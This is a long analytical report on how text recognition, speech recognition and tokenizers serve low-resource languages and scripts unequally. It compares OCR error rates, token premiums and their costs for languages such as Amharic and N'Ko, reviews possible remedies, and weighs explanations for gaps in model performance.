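Text recognition looks far better when coverage is measured by language instead of by script. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, tested dots.ocr on computer-generated pages in over 200 languages and found an average character error rate (CER) of 7.9 percent. On the 148 low-resource scripts of *GlotOCR Bench*, the same model's CER was 82.6 percent. The results are compatible because the languages in the first test use only 31 scripts. An advertised number of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can read a script such as N'Ko.

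These scores may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, and GPT-4.1 was a year old when it was tested. Kargaran and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well have improved on Khmer and Ethiopic. The results are better evidence about models a small organisation could afford in early 2026.

### Computer-made images and real pages

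All the images in *GlotOCR Bench* are computer-generated, including those made to look old. When Kargaran and colleagues tested the six best systems on the aged versions, all six scored lower. Even in Latin script, GPT-4.1 lost about 14 percent of its score and olmOCR-2 about 20 percent. The losses were larger in mid-resource scripts.

Systems that seem equally good on clean images can perform differently on real pages. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Aditya Pratap Singh, 2026) tested ten systems on 100 clean, computer-generated images of Hindi sentences and 300 scans of real print. The scores below measure how closely the output matches the original in short runs of characters and words, where 100 is a perfect match.

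| System | Clean images | Real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 |

The fall from the first column to the second is hard to interpret because the scans were words and short phrases from old Sanskrit books, so the language and the length of the text changed along with the image. The differences within the second column are more informative, because every system received the same scans. GPT-5.5 did much worse than Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, and olmOCR-7B did poorly although its developers built it for documents. A buyer who relied on results for English or for clean Hindi images could choose a system that reads such scans poorly.

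Other document tests show similar results. On *MORE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, HunyuanOCR scored 97.5 in Latin script, 80.2 in Arabic and 70.8 in a group of less common scripts. *SEA-Vision* (2026) uses material from real sources in 11 languages of Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. It reports that models that do well in English and Chinese do substantially worse in many of the others.

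Specialised systems can read unusual scripts accurately. *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026) describes a small recogniser for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia written in Ethiopic script, that transcribed 97.2 percent of 5,000 printed samples without error. The best general system in *GlotOCR Bench* reached 65 percent in Ethiopic under a looser standard, though on different images. Digits were the Tigrinya system's largest source of error, which is a concern if it is used to read prices or doses.

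Extra training can still leave a high error rate. In *FTibSuite* (2026), training a vision-language model on Tibetan images raised the share of lines it transcribed exactly from 0.1 to 36.2 percent. After training, its character error rate (CER) was still 28 percent, and it often made mistakes on images with low resolution or cluttered backgrounds.

### Invented text and blank replies

A system that cannot transcribe an image could return nothing, or report that it does not recognise the script. Most do neither. Kargaran and colleagues checked which script each output was in and averaged the results over all scripts and systems:

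| Output | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| the correct script | 12.5 |
| a different script | 68.4 |
| stray symbols, repeated digits and similar debris | 13.1 |
| nothing | 6.0 |

Systems often replaced the script in the image with a related script that was better supported, such as Arabic for Syriac or Greek for Coptic. They also substituted unrelated scripts, most often turning Adlam into Thai or Latin. Kargaran and colleagues infer that the models fall back on scripts that were common in their training.

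Telling the model which script to expect, for example by adding "this is N'Ko" to a request, rarely helps. When GPT-4.1 was given the name of the language, the name of the script and a list of every character in the image, its score did not change in 125 of 149 scripts, and the average gain was 0.7 points. Chinese gained over 20 points, probably because the list ruled out thousands of other characters.

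The 68.4 percent figure counts scripts no longer in use as heavily as those in use today, and it does not describe the results for Khmer. Gemini and GPT-4.1 answered in Khmer script for every Khmer image but got most or all of the sentences wrong. These errors are harder to notice than output in the wrong script. An N'Ko reader who gets Arabic letters back sees the failure at once, but a clerk who cannot read Khmer, or a program that files Khmer documents, has no such warning.

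Fluent errors are even harder to catch. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that vision-language models may rely on patterns in the language when the image is unclear. The output can then be a plausible word that is not on the page. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong dose from a medicine label has no reason to take another photograph or ask a neighbour to read it, as they could if the output were blank.

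Gemini and dots.ocr had the same average accuracy in low-resource scripts, but dots.ocr is the safer choice for a script that neither can transcribe, because it is less likely to return text in the wrong script. Across all scripts, dots.ocr returned the wrong script 38 percent of the time and nothing 42 percent of the time, compared with 70 and 0.5 percent for Gemini.

Common ways of scoring do not reward this caution. *GlotOCR Bench* caps the CER at 100 percent, so a blank and a page of invented text get the same score. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center's *Tibetan OCR Leaderboard* also counts a skipped page as a full error. This rule prevents a system from improving its average by skipping difficult pages, but it also means that a developer gains nothing by teaching a system to decline. Reporting the share of pages a system attempts, alongside its accuracy on those pages, would solve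 both problems.

An average can also hide rare but complete failures. Singh found that DeepSeek-OCR had a median CER of 1.5 percent on blurred Hindi images, the lowest of any system he tested on them, but a mean of 74 percent. The mean was so high because the model repeated itself on 2 percent of the images, in one case producing 71 times as much text as the original. Meng and colleagues saw endless repetition in dots.ocr too. Such repetition is easy for a program to detect, and running dots.ocr again on the affected pages, with more randomness in its output, reduced its average CER from 7.9 to 5.7 percent.

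### Speech recognition

Speech could let people ask a system questions without typing if they do not write their language or if the system cannot transcribe their script. It does not replace text recognition, because someone with a printed N'Ko label would still need a person to read it aloud.

The system with the widest coverage is Meta's Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition). Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Omnilingual ASR* that it handles more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier speech recogniser had covered. One part of the system learns the patterns of speech from recordings without transcripts, which are much easier to collect than transcribed ones. Another part, similar to a language model, learns from transcribed recordings to turn those patterns into text. The versions range from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, and the smallest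 can run on low-power devices, which matters where internet access is poor or expensive.

A system can cover a language and still transcribe it poorly. When Meta announced the system, it reported a character error rate below 10 percent in 78 percent of the languages, which leaves roughly 350 languages at or above that rate. Even a rate just under 10 percent may not produce a usable transcript. In a language whose words average five letters, it could mean an error in almost every second word if the errors fell in different words. A reader might still follow the meaning, but a program searching for the name of a medicine might miss it.

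The recordings available for many languages also differ from everyday speech. Keren and colleagues note that one collection of nearly 700 languages consists of Bible recordings and lacks variety in subject, reading style and speakers. Another, with over 4,000 languages, is also mostly religious. If a test uses similar recordings, a low error rate shows that the system can transcribe clearly read scripture, but not how well it would transcribe a worried parent speaking on a cheap phone in a noisy room.

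Meta tried to widen the range by paying native speakers, recruited by local organisations, to make new recordings. The resulting collection covers more than 300 languages, with an average of 10 hours of transcribed speech in each. This is an advance, since many of these languages had no such collection before, but ten hours is little material for capturing differences of age, accent and dialect. Independent tests on unscripted speech, with results for each language, would give users a much better idea of what to expect.

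Recognition is harder to score fairly in languages with no standard spelling. If a reference transcript in romanised Hindi has "nahin" and the system writes "nahi", the CER is 20 percent although the system recognised the word correctly. Keren and colleagues list variable spelling among the main difficulties of recognising less-supported languages. For these languages, it would be more useful to check whether a speaker accepts the transcript, or whether the voice service does what the caller asked.

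Omnilingual ASR also lets people add a language that Meta left out by giving the system a few recordings with transcripts, which it uses as examples without further training. According to Keren and colleagues, the results are reasonable but not yet as good as those for languages in the training data. Communities could therefore start without a large budget or expert help, but they would still need someone to write the transcripts, which is hardest in languages that people rarely write.

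A voice service for someone who cannot read must recognise the caller's speech, understand the transcript, produce a correct answer and speak it aloud in the caller's language. The script of the transcript can affect the answer even if the caller never sees any text. A recogniser for Punjabi must produce Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi or Latin letters, and the language model that receives the transcript may answer more accurately when given one script than another. A developer can choose the script that works best, but should test the whole service from spoken question to spoken answer.

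## The cost of the same message in different scripts

The same message needs more tokens in some languages and scripts than in others. As a result, two people can ask the same question and get equally good answers, yet one may pay several times as much, wait longer and reach the conversation's length limit sooner.

### From a greeting to its tokens

The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") has three characters, two fewer than "hello". But it takes nine bytes in UTF-8, compared with five for "hello", because each Ethiopic character takes three bytes.

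A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. "Hello" is frequent in almost any sample of text from which developers build one, so byte-pair encoding usually makes it a single token. The count for ሰላም depends on how much Amharic the sample contained:

| Sequences the tokenizer joins | Tokens in ሰላም |
|---|---|
| none | 9 |
| the first two bytes, which are the same in all three characters | 6 |
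| each whole character | 3 |
| the whole word | 1 |

Text in a script that was rare in the sample stays near the top of this table, in fragments smaller than a character.

### A bill, a waiting time and a context window

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared 997 English sentences with their translations. With the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, the Amharic translations needed 5.91 times as many tokens as the English sentences.

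Suppose that in English, the parent's question to a chatbot about a dose of medicine is 50 tokens long and the reply is 200, and that the model generates 50 tokens per second. The provider charges $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The context window, the most tokens the model can take into account at once, is 128,000.

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the question and reply | 250 | 1,478 |
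| Cost of 100,000 such exchanges | $213 | $1,256 |
| Time to generate the reply | 4 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Exchanges that fit in the context window | 512 | 86 |

The waiting time matters less if the reply appears on the screen as the model generates it. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports about nine tokens per Amharic word for this tokenizer, so fifty tokens per second is more than five words per second, which is faster than most people read. But a service that checks the complete reply for dangerous advice before showing it would make the parent wait the full 24 seconds.

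Evidence from direct speed measurements is weak. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) gave two older models the same sentences in two writing systems. One version had about three times as many tokens per word and ran 16.5 times slower. Some of a language model's work grows with the square of the number of tokens, so tripling the tokens can more than triple the processing time. But even if all the work grew that way, the reported token counts would imply a slowdown of only 8 to 11 times, so something else probably contributed. The paper also does not name the scripts, and converting a sentence to the other script and back introduced errors equal to 31 percent of its length.

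Long conversations can further widen the price gap between languages. Many applications send the whole conversation to the model again with each new message, and some providers charge a higher rate for long inputs. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, simulates this for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs $2 per million input tokens up to 200,000 tokens and $4 beyond that. Each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English and 1.41 times as many in French. The French conversation passes 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, a French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one. Many providers charge less for text they have processed before, which would reduce the amounts in this example.

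### Tokens per word and tokens per message

Two papers established the problem in 2023. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The most extreme case was Shan, a language of Myanmar, on the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens.

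Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, estimated that a Telugu speaker might pay five times as much as an English speaker for equivalent use of ChatGPT. The context window was then 4,096 tokens. In a test of summarising news articles, most Telugu and Amharic items left no room for even one worked example, which usually improved results in other languages.

Newer tokenizers have lower premiums, but large ones remain. Somide tested 11 tokenizers on African languages, with 19 languages in the main comparison. Every language needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, while Amharic needed 7.4 times as many and N'Ko 8.9. Google's Gemma 4 did much better on Ethiopic script, averaging 2.65 for Amharic and Tigrinya.

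These are ratios of tokens per word, and people pay for messages. The two are related as follows:

ratio of tokens per message = ratio of tokens per word × ratio of words per message

Amharic often expresses in one word what takes several in English. Churchill and Skiena's whole-text premium of 5.91 and Somide's per-word premium of 7.4 come from the same tokenizer and the same collection of translated sentences, so they imply that the Amharic versions have about 20 percent fewer words than the English. For French, the per-word premium on this tokenizer is the lower of the two, at 1.18 in Somide's audit compared with 1.36 for whole texts in Serval's.

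The same problem affects Somide's cost estimates. For a service with a million exchanges a month on GPT-5, Somide calculates a yearly bill of $183,000 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, assuming 1,000 words in each direction in both languages. With a premium of 5.91 for messages with the same meaning, the Amharic bill would be about $1.08 million, which is still about $900,000 more than the English bill.

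Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, avoids the problem by counting all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the two methods give quite different results:

| Language | Tokens per word, English = 1 (Somide) | Tokens for the same text, English = 1 (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
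| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

Zulu looks more expensive than Hausa per word but cheaper per text. Zulu builds long words out of many parts, so each word takes more tokens but a message needs fewer words. A company that used the first column to estimate its costs would overestimate the cost of Zulu and underestimate the cost of Hausa.

The second column is closer to what a user would pay, but it is based on one legal document, and some translations are wordier than others. Some of the figures may also be wrong. Câmara's premium for Vietnamese is 3.56, whereas Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 on the same tokenizer. A difference in subject matter could hardly explain so large a gap. The files may store each accented letter as a plain letter followed by separate marks, which would add tokens. Yoruba also uses many accents, so its true premium may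 be lower than 3.14.

### Tokenizers of current models

Serval counted tokens in professional translations of 123 news documents, using the tokenizers of models widely used in 2026. The table shows the premiums for six languages on five of these tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Simplified | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
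| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 14.32 |

The choice of model makes little difference to French speakers but a large one to Khmer speakers. Khmer's token count relative to English is almost six times as high with Mistral's tokenizer as with Gemma's. The median across all 124 translations was between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer.

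Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, so Serval used the company's free counting service to measure the one that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share. The premium was 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. These figures look ordinary even though the tokenizer cuts all text more finely than the others do. It produced 84,000 tokens for the English documents, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. The premium compares French with English at a single provider, so a French speaker would have to compare the cost of a whole document to find out which provider is cheaper.

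Serval did not measure GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, and it did not measure Claude in any low-resource language. Its results therefore do not show what Amharic and Khmer speakers would pay to use the strongest models.

### How much depends on the script

In Somide's audit, African languages in Latin script averaged a premium of about 1.8 on GPT-5's tokenizer, and the two in Ethiopic script averaged about 7.1. But a language in Latin script can have a higher premium than one in another script. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about fixing Python programs into five languages. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba, which is written in Latin script, had the highest premium at 2.37, followed by Tamil at 2.09, Hindi at 1.72, Bengali at 1.56 and Arabic at 1.44.

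Yoruba spelling helps explain this. Writers mark tones with accents and some vowels with a dot below, and a letter with both, such as ọ̀, takes five bytes in UTF-8, compared with one for a plain "o". The exact figure is uncertain because the Yoruba texts were machine translations that no Yoruba speaker had fully checked, but Câmara also found a higher premium for Yoruba than for Tamil or Hindi on this tokenizer.

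The ranking also depends on the tokenizer. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Roy and colleagues found premiums of 3.18 for Yoruba, 4.86 for Hindi and 6.55 for Tamil. OpenAI's tokenizer handles the Indian scripts much better than Qwen's does, but it improves less on Yoruba.

N'Ko also shows the importance of a tokenizer's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use. N'Ko characters take two bytes each, fewer than Ethiopic characters, yet N'Ko's premium is higher than Amharic's on GPT-5's tokenizer. Six of Somide's 11 tokenizers, from four companies and with vocabularies of very different sizes, gave the same 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word, as would be expected if all six left nearly every character in separate bytes. Only Qwen 3 did clearly better, with 7.47.

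Comparing one language in two scripts is again more informative. The sentences Churchill and Skiena used include Tamasheq, a language of the Sahara, in both Latin letters and Tifinagh, the traditional script of the Berber languages. Averaged over ten tokenizers, Tamasheq had the largest drop in premium between scripts. The drop must come from the script and how well the tokenizers cover it.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, trained an ordinary tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 on text in 101 languages. Central Atlas Tamazight, a related language written in Tifinagh, needed 8.6 times as many tokens as English.

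Somide intended to make similar comparisons but could not. The test of Hausa in Latin and Arabic scripts failed for lack of translated text in the Arabic script, so the premium of about 8 that Somide's advice to developers gives for that script was not measured. The audit gives premiums of 8.9 for N'Ko and 2.0 for Bambara in Latin letters. People also write Bambara in N'Ko, but the collection of translations treats N'Ko as a separate language, so the two translations may differ in wording as well as script.

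### Falling prices and flat subscriptions

One reply to these findings is that the premium hardly matters because tokens are becoming so cheap. Somide's estimates for N'Ko partly support this. The service that would cost $1.63 million a year on GPT-5 would cost $58,700 on Llama 4, an open model from Meta. That is less than a third of what the English service would cost on GPT-5.

The ratio to English is about 8.9 on both models, but the N'Ko service's extra cost falls from $1.45 million to $52,000. For an organisation with a fixed budget, that amount matters more than the ratio, so lower prices reduce the harm even when the relative inequality stays the same. Lower prices don't shorten waiting times or let more text fit in the context window, and a cheap model is useful only if it answers well in the language.

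The same caution applies to choosing a model for its tokenizer. Somide argues that developers can do so without a predictable loss of quality, because premiums and GPT-4o's accuracy were uncorrelated across 15 African languages. But that result compares languages within one model, so it does not show how quality changes when a developer replaces GPT-5 with Gemma 4, which changes much more than the tokenizer.

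A second reply is that most people use a free chatbot or pay a flat subscription, so they never pay by the token. This holds for individuals' bills, but a clinic that builds its own service still pays for each token. Ahia and colleagues also noted in 2023 that free services mostly limited daily use to a small number of tokens. With a limit of 50,000 tokens a day, the parent in the example above could have 200 exchanges in English but only 33 in Amharic. A provider could avoid this by limiting the number of messages instead.

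Charging by the character would not make prices equal. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text has 1.42 times as many characters in Shan as in English, and 0.34 times as many in Simplified Chinese, so a Shan speaker would pay about four times as much as a Chinese speaker.

A provider could instead charge less per token in languages with high premiums. Bills would be fairer, but the model would still have to process the extra tokens, so responses would still be slower and someone would have to pay for the extra computation.

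### Larger vocabularies

The most direct remedy is a vocabulary that covers more scripts. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and used much more non-English text. In Somide's audit, the average premium for Ethiopic script fell from 9.3 to 3.2, while English stayed at about 1.23 tokens per word.

A large vocabulary alone doesn't guarantee a low premium. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, has a vocabulary of 255,000 tokens, almost as large as Gemma 4's 262,000, but its premium for Amharic is 8.1, compared with 2.5 for Gemma 4. A large vocabulary also takes up memory, because the model stores a set of parameters for every token. This is a real drawback for small models that run on phones.

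### Different training text for the tokenizer

In a vocabulary of fixed size, a place given to one language is not available to another. The disadvantage of sharing can be small at first. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 tokens on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it to three quarters reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3 percent and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8 percent.

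Languages outside the mixture can need many more tokens. Serval also built a tokenizer for French and English with a vocabulary the same size as Mistral's. It used 11.5 percent fewer tokens than Mistral's for French and 3.7 percent fewer for English, but 30 percent more for Spanish, 38 percent more for German and over twice as many for Chinese.

Câmara reports that 11 of 13 languages in Latin script from Africa, Asia and the Americas had lower premiums on the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese, than on any of six widely used tokenizers. Guarani's premium was 1.61, compared with 2.11 on the best of the others. English itself needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as Portuguese on Tucano's tokenizer, and a higher English token count lowers every other language's premium, so Guarani's lower premium does not show that it needs fewer tokens there. In non-Latin scripts,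 the tokenizer replaced up to half of the text with a symbol for "unknown".

Kim and Jung tested the effect of sharing a vocabulary more equally among many languages. The table shows the average number of tokens per sentence for their ordinary tokenizer and three alternatives, each with a 32,000-token vocabulary. The rare scripts are Tibetan, Myanmar, Ol Chiki and Tifinagh.

| Tokenizer | English | Chinese, Japanese and Korean | Seven languages in rare scripts | All 204 language versions |
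|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 42.4 | 275.7 | 71.9 |
| Equal limit on training text per language | 37.0 | 59.0 | 272.6 | 67.9 |
| Tokens may span several words | 33.1 | 43.6 | 245.7 | 74.2 |
| Shorter encoding for three-byte characters | 31.1 | 42.4 | 219.7 | 69.9 |

The equal limit lowered the average token count by almost 6 percent, but English needed 19 percent more tokens and the East Asian languages 39 percent more. It hardly helped the rare scripts, because most of them did not appear in the training text.

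Under the equal limit, the average token count fell from 2.3 to 1.8 times the English count, mostly because English needed more tokens. If English had stayed at 31.2 tokens, the ratio would have been about 2.2. The Gini coefficient of the premiums, which excludes English, rose slightly from 0.218 to 0.228. A developer could therefore accurately report either a smaller gap to English or greater inequality among the other languages for the same tokenizer.

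Equal training text does not guarantee equal token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same content in different scripts, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, and token counts still differed between scripts.

### Other encodings

The last row of the table shows Kim and Jung's own proposal. Their tokenizer keeps one-byte and two-byte characters in UTF-8 and converts three-byte characters to UTF-16, where they take two bytes. It reduced the token count by 34.7 percent for Santali in Ol Chiki, 31.9 percent for Central Atlas Tamazight and 0.3 percent for English. Of the 204 language versions, 189 needed fewer tokens and 15 needed more.

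An earlier method, which used UTF-16 for all text, made the premiums more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.160, but an English sentence needed 41.3 tokens instead of 31.2. Kim and Jung's mixed encoding makes the premiums less equal, with a coefficient of 0.198, but it is better for English speakers and no worse for most others. The mixed encoding seems clearly preferable unless one values equality for its own sake.

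With the mixed encoding, Santali's count is still about seven times that of English. N'Ko does not benefit directly, because its characters already take two bytes. The reduction in the Gini coefficient fell from 9.4 percent with a vocabulary of 32,000 to 1.9 percent with 256,000. When the training text imitated the mixtures that companies are thought to use, the reduction was between 5.5 and 10 percent at commercial vocabulary sizes. Small language models trained with the new tokenizer performed about as well as those trained with the ordinary one. A developer would have to train a new model to use the new tokenizer, because it cannot be added to a finished one.

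### Models without tokenizers

Some models read bytes directly, so they can process a script without having its characters in a vocabulary. This reduces the differences in length between languages but does not eliminate them, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. Petrov and colleagues found that ByT5, one such model, needed 3.94 times as many bytes for Shan as for English, and 0.93 times as many for Simplified Chinese.

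Most of this gain in equality comes from making English text longer, since "hello" goes from one unit to five. MYTE, an encoding that gives short codes to common parts of words, has a similar effect. In Kim and Jung's tests, its Gini coefficient was 0.118, about half the 0.228 of an ordinary tokenizer trained on the same text. But everyone's text became longer. The average English sentence went from 37 units to 109, and the average sentence in the seven languages with rare scripts went from 273 to 349.

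A model can be designed so that longer sequences don't require proportionally more computation. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Churchill and Skiena describe, groups bytes and starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. The main part of the model processes these groups instead of single bytes. Researchers would need to test separately whether the groups carry equal amounts of meaning in Amharic and English.

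Kim and Jung's encoding, which combines the methods, shortened the input to byte-reading models by 29 to 33 percent in all 39 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, and did not lengthen it in any language tested.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

Training a new model is expensive, so Churchill and Skiena tried adding tokens to an existing one, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave a token to each character that lacked one. The most successful method of estimating a new token's parameters was to average those of the pieces it replaced. Text without such characters, which includes most text in Latin script, is tokenized exactly as before.

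Churchill and Skiena then compared the model's internal state before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means no difference. The result was 0.98 for Traditional Chinese, 0.76 for Shan and 0.62 for Amharic. The model seems to treat shortened Amharic quite differently from the original, but they did not test whether its answers got worse. Serval's attempt with French, which added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, modestly lowered the length premium from 1.56 to 1.43.

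If developers give each character in a small script its own token before training, those tokens take up very little of the vocabulary. N'Ko has about 60 characters. If each had its own token, a typical N'Ko word would need about six tokens instead of 11, and the 60 tokens would take up 0.03 percent of a vocabulary of 200,000.

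## Causes of the gaps and whether they can be avoided

N'Ko text is expensive to process because tokenizers lack tokens for N'Ko characters, which developers could add at little cost. The reason models also give worse answers in some languages is less clear. Those languages may be harder for a model to learn, there may be too little text in them, or developers may make poor use of the text that exists. Each explanation can be partly true, but they call for different responses. If a language such as Finnish is hard to learn because of its grammar, developers can't change that, but they can change their training methods, and communities can collect more text.

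### Are some languages harder to learn?

A Finnish noun has more than a dozen case endings, where English mostly uses separate words such as "in" and "from". A model therefore gets fewer examples of each form of the noun. As Shani and colleagues recount, Ryan Cotterell and colleagues compared 21 languages in 2018 and found that language models did worse in those with richer word endings.

Later studies traced much of this effect to unequal training. If Punjabi needs twice as many bytes as English for the same content, a model trained on equal numbers of bytes in each language gets only half as much content in Punjabi. After reviewing this research, Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages rarely reflect inherent difficulty. The gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how the tokenizer splits words, how efficiently the encoding stores them and how much content the model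 receives. However, the gaps may not disappear, and most of this evidence comes from standard models and test sets that may under-represent languages with very little text.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, and measured how prediction error fell as the models and the amount of training grew. The six curves were nearly parallel, so extra text and parameters brought similar benefits in every language. Progress slowed in Hindi and Swahili only when training had to repeat the limited text many times. This looks much more like a shortage of text than a difficulty with the languages.

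Parallel curves show equal rates of improvement, but the levels of error can still differ. These levels are harder to compare because, as *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) points out, a language model predicts written forms, and two translations with the same meaning still differ in form. One translation may simply have more predictable spelling.

It is also hard to tell how much of a gap comes from the language itself and how much from poor design. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) cites evidence that models do worse on languages with long, many-part words because tokenizers encode them inefficiently, and adds that a tokenizer's performance depends closely on how a language builds its words. Such a language is harder for a model with today's usual tokenizer, but may not be for one with a different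 tokenizer.

### Too little text or poor use of it

Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) take the opposite view to Shani and colleagues. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, they write that the only solution is to build high-quality training datasets for low-resource languages, and that there is no technical workaround. But their study compares how many people use AI in different countries and does not test any way of improving a model, so it offers no evidence that new datasets work better than the alternatives.

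Their claim is surely right for a language with no text at all, since a model would have nothing to learn from, but it is too strong for languages that have some. Yu and colleagues greatly improved Qwen 3 8B in African languages while relying largely on existing collections of text, so much of the original shortfall came from how the model's developer had used the available material.

To separate the possible causes of a gap, researchers could take one language, such as Amharic, and change one thing at a time. If accuracy rises when they keep the same text but improve the tokenizer or give Amharic a larger share of the training, the original design caused part of the gap. If accuracy rises further when they add new text, a shortage of text also contributed. To test whether Amharic is inherently harder to learn, they could train separate models on the same content in Amharic and English, with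 equally efficient tokenizers, and see whether a gap remained. This last test needs a large body of accurately translated text, which low-resource languages lack.

Comparing many models on the same languages is easier but less conclusive. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tested speech recognisers in 50 languages. The best character error rate was 1 percent in Haitian Creole and 2 percent in both Finnish and Southern Pastaza Quechua, but 30 percent in Nigerian Fulfulde and 37 percent in Tibetan. The paper argues that when every model fails in the same way, the data for that language is the more likely cause. However, the same pattern would appear if the language were inherently difficult or if all the models shared a weakness. The good results are more informative because Finnish and Quechua both build long words from many parts, which shows that this feature does not prevent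 low error rates, at least in speech recognition.

### What predicts a language's score

Uppadhyay and colleagues tried to predict which languages models would do badly in. They tested seven open models, with about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks that together covered 63 languages. They class nine of the benchmarks as tests of understanding, and these consist mostly of multiple-choice knowledge questions. They class the other six as tests of reasoning, and these include mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense. The table shows average scores for languages in each of the resource classes that Joshi and colleagues defined, where class 5 has the most data.

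| Resource class | Understanding | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Different benchmarks cover different languages, which could distort these averages, but the order of the classes stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for this. Languages that were hard for one model were also mostly hard for the others. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the agreement between the models' rankings was about 0.75 on the median benchmark.

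The researchers then fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a benchmark effect, a language effect, a model effect and noise. Scores in a typical language were 8 or 9 points away from the average. Next, they added facts about each language: its resource class, script and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sound and geography. The share of the differences that these facts explain is:

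share explained = 1 − (remaining variance between languages ÷ original variance between languages)

The result was 79 percent for understanding (90 percent interval: 57 to 93) and 92 percent for reasoning (90 percent interval: 73 to 99).

A further version of the statistical model added two measurements that depend on both the language and the AI model: the number of tokens per word, and how closely the AI model's internal representation of the language resembles its representation of English. To measure this similarity, the researchers gave the AI model the same sentences in both languages and compared the activity patterns in its middle layer. This similarity was the best single predictor. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a score 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

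These results do not show that making a language's representation more like English would raise its scores. Training on more Hindi text may make a model both answer more accurately in Hindi and represent Hindi more like English. In that case, forcing the representations together might not raise scores. Uppadhyay and colleagues accept that their findings are correlations and that causal claims need controlled training experiments.

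The explained shares of 79 and 92 percent need the same caution. Script may predict low scores because tokenizers handle some scripts badly, because little text exists in those scripts, or both. A term for Hangul, the Korean script, can also reflect anything else unusual about Korean. Developers may still be able to close a gap that is predictable from script and resource class, although Uppadhyay and colleagues call most of the gap "structural".

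Their results also suggest that developers' choices may matter. Even with all the predictors included, some models scored about 5 points higher or lower in a particular language than expected. The researchers attribute this to training data that companies do not disclose. The number of tokens per word had no clear average effect on reasoning, but its effect varied by about 6 points between models. Splitting words into many tokens may therefore harm one model's answers and hardly affect another's.

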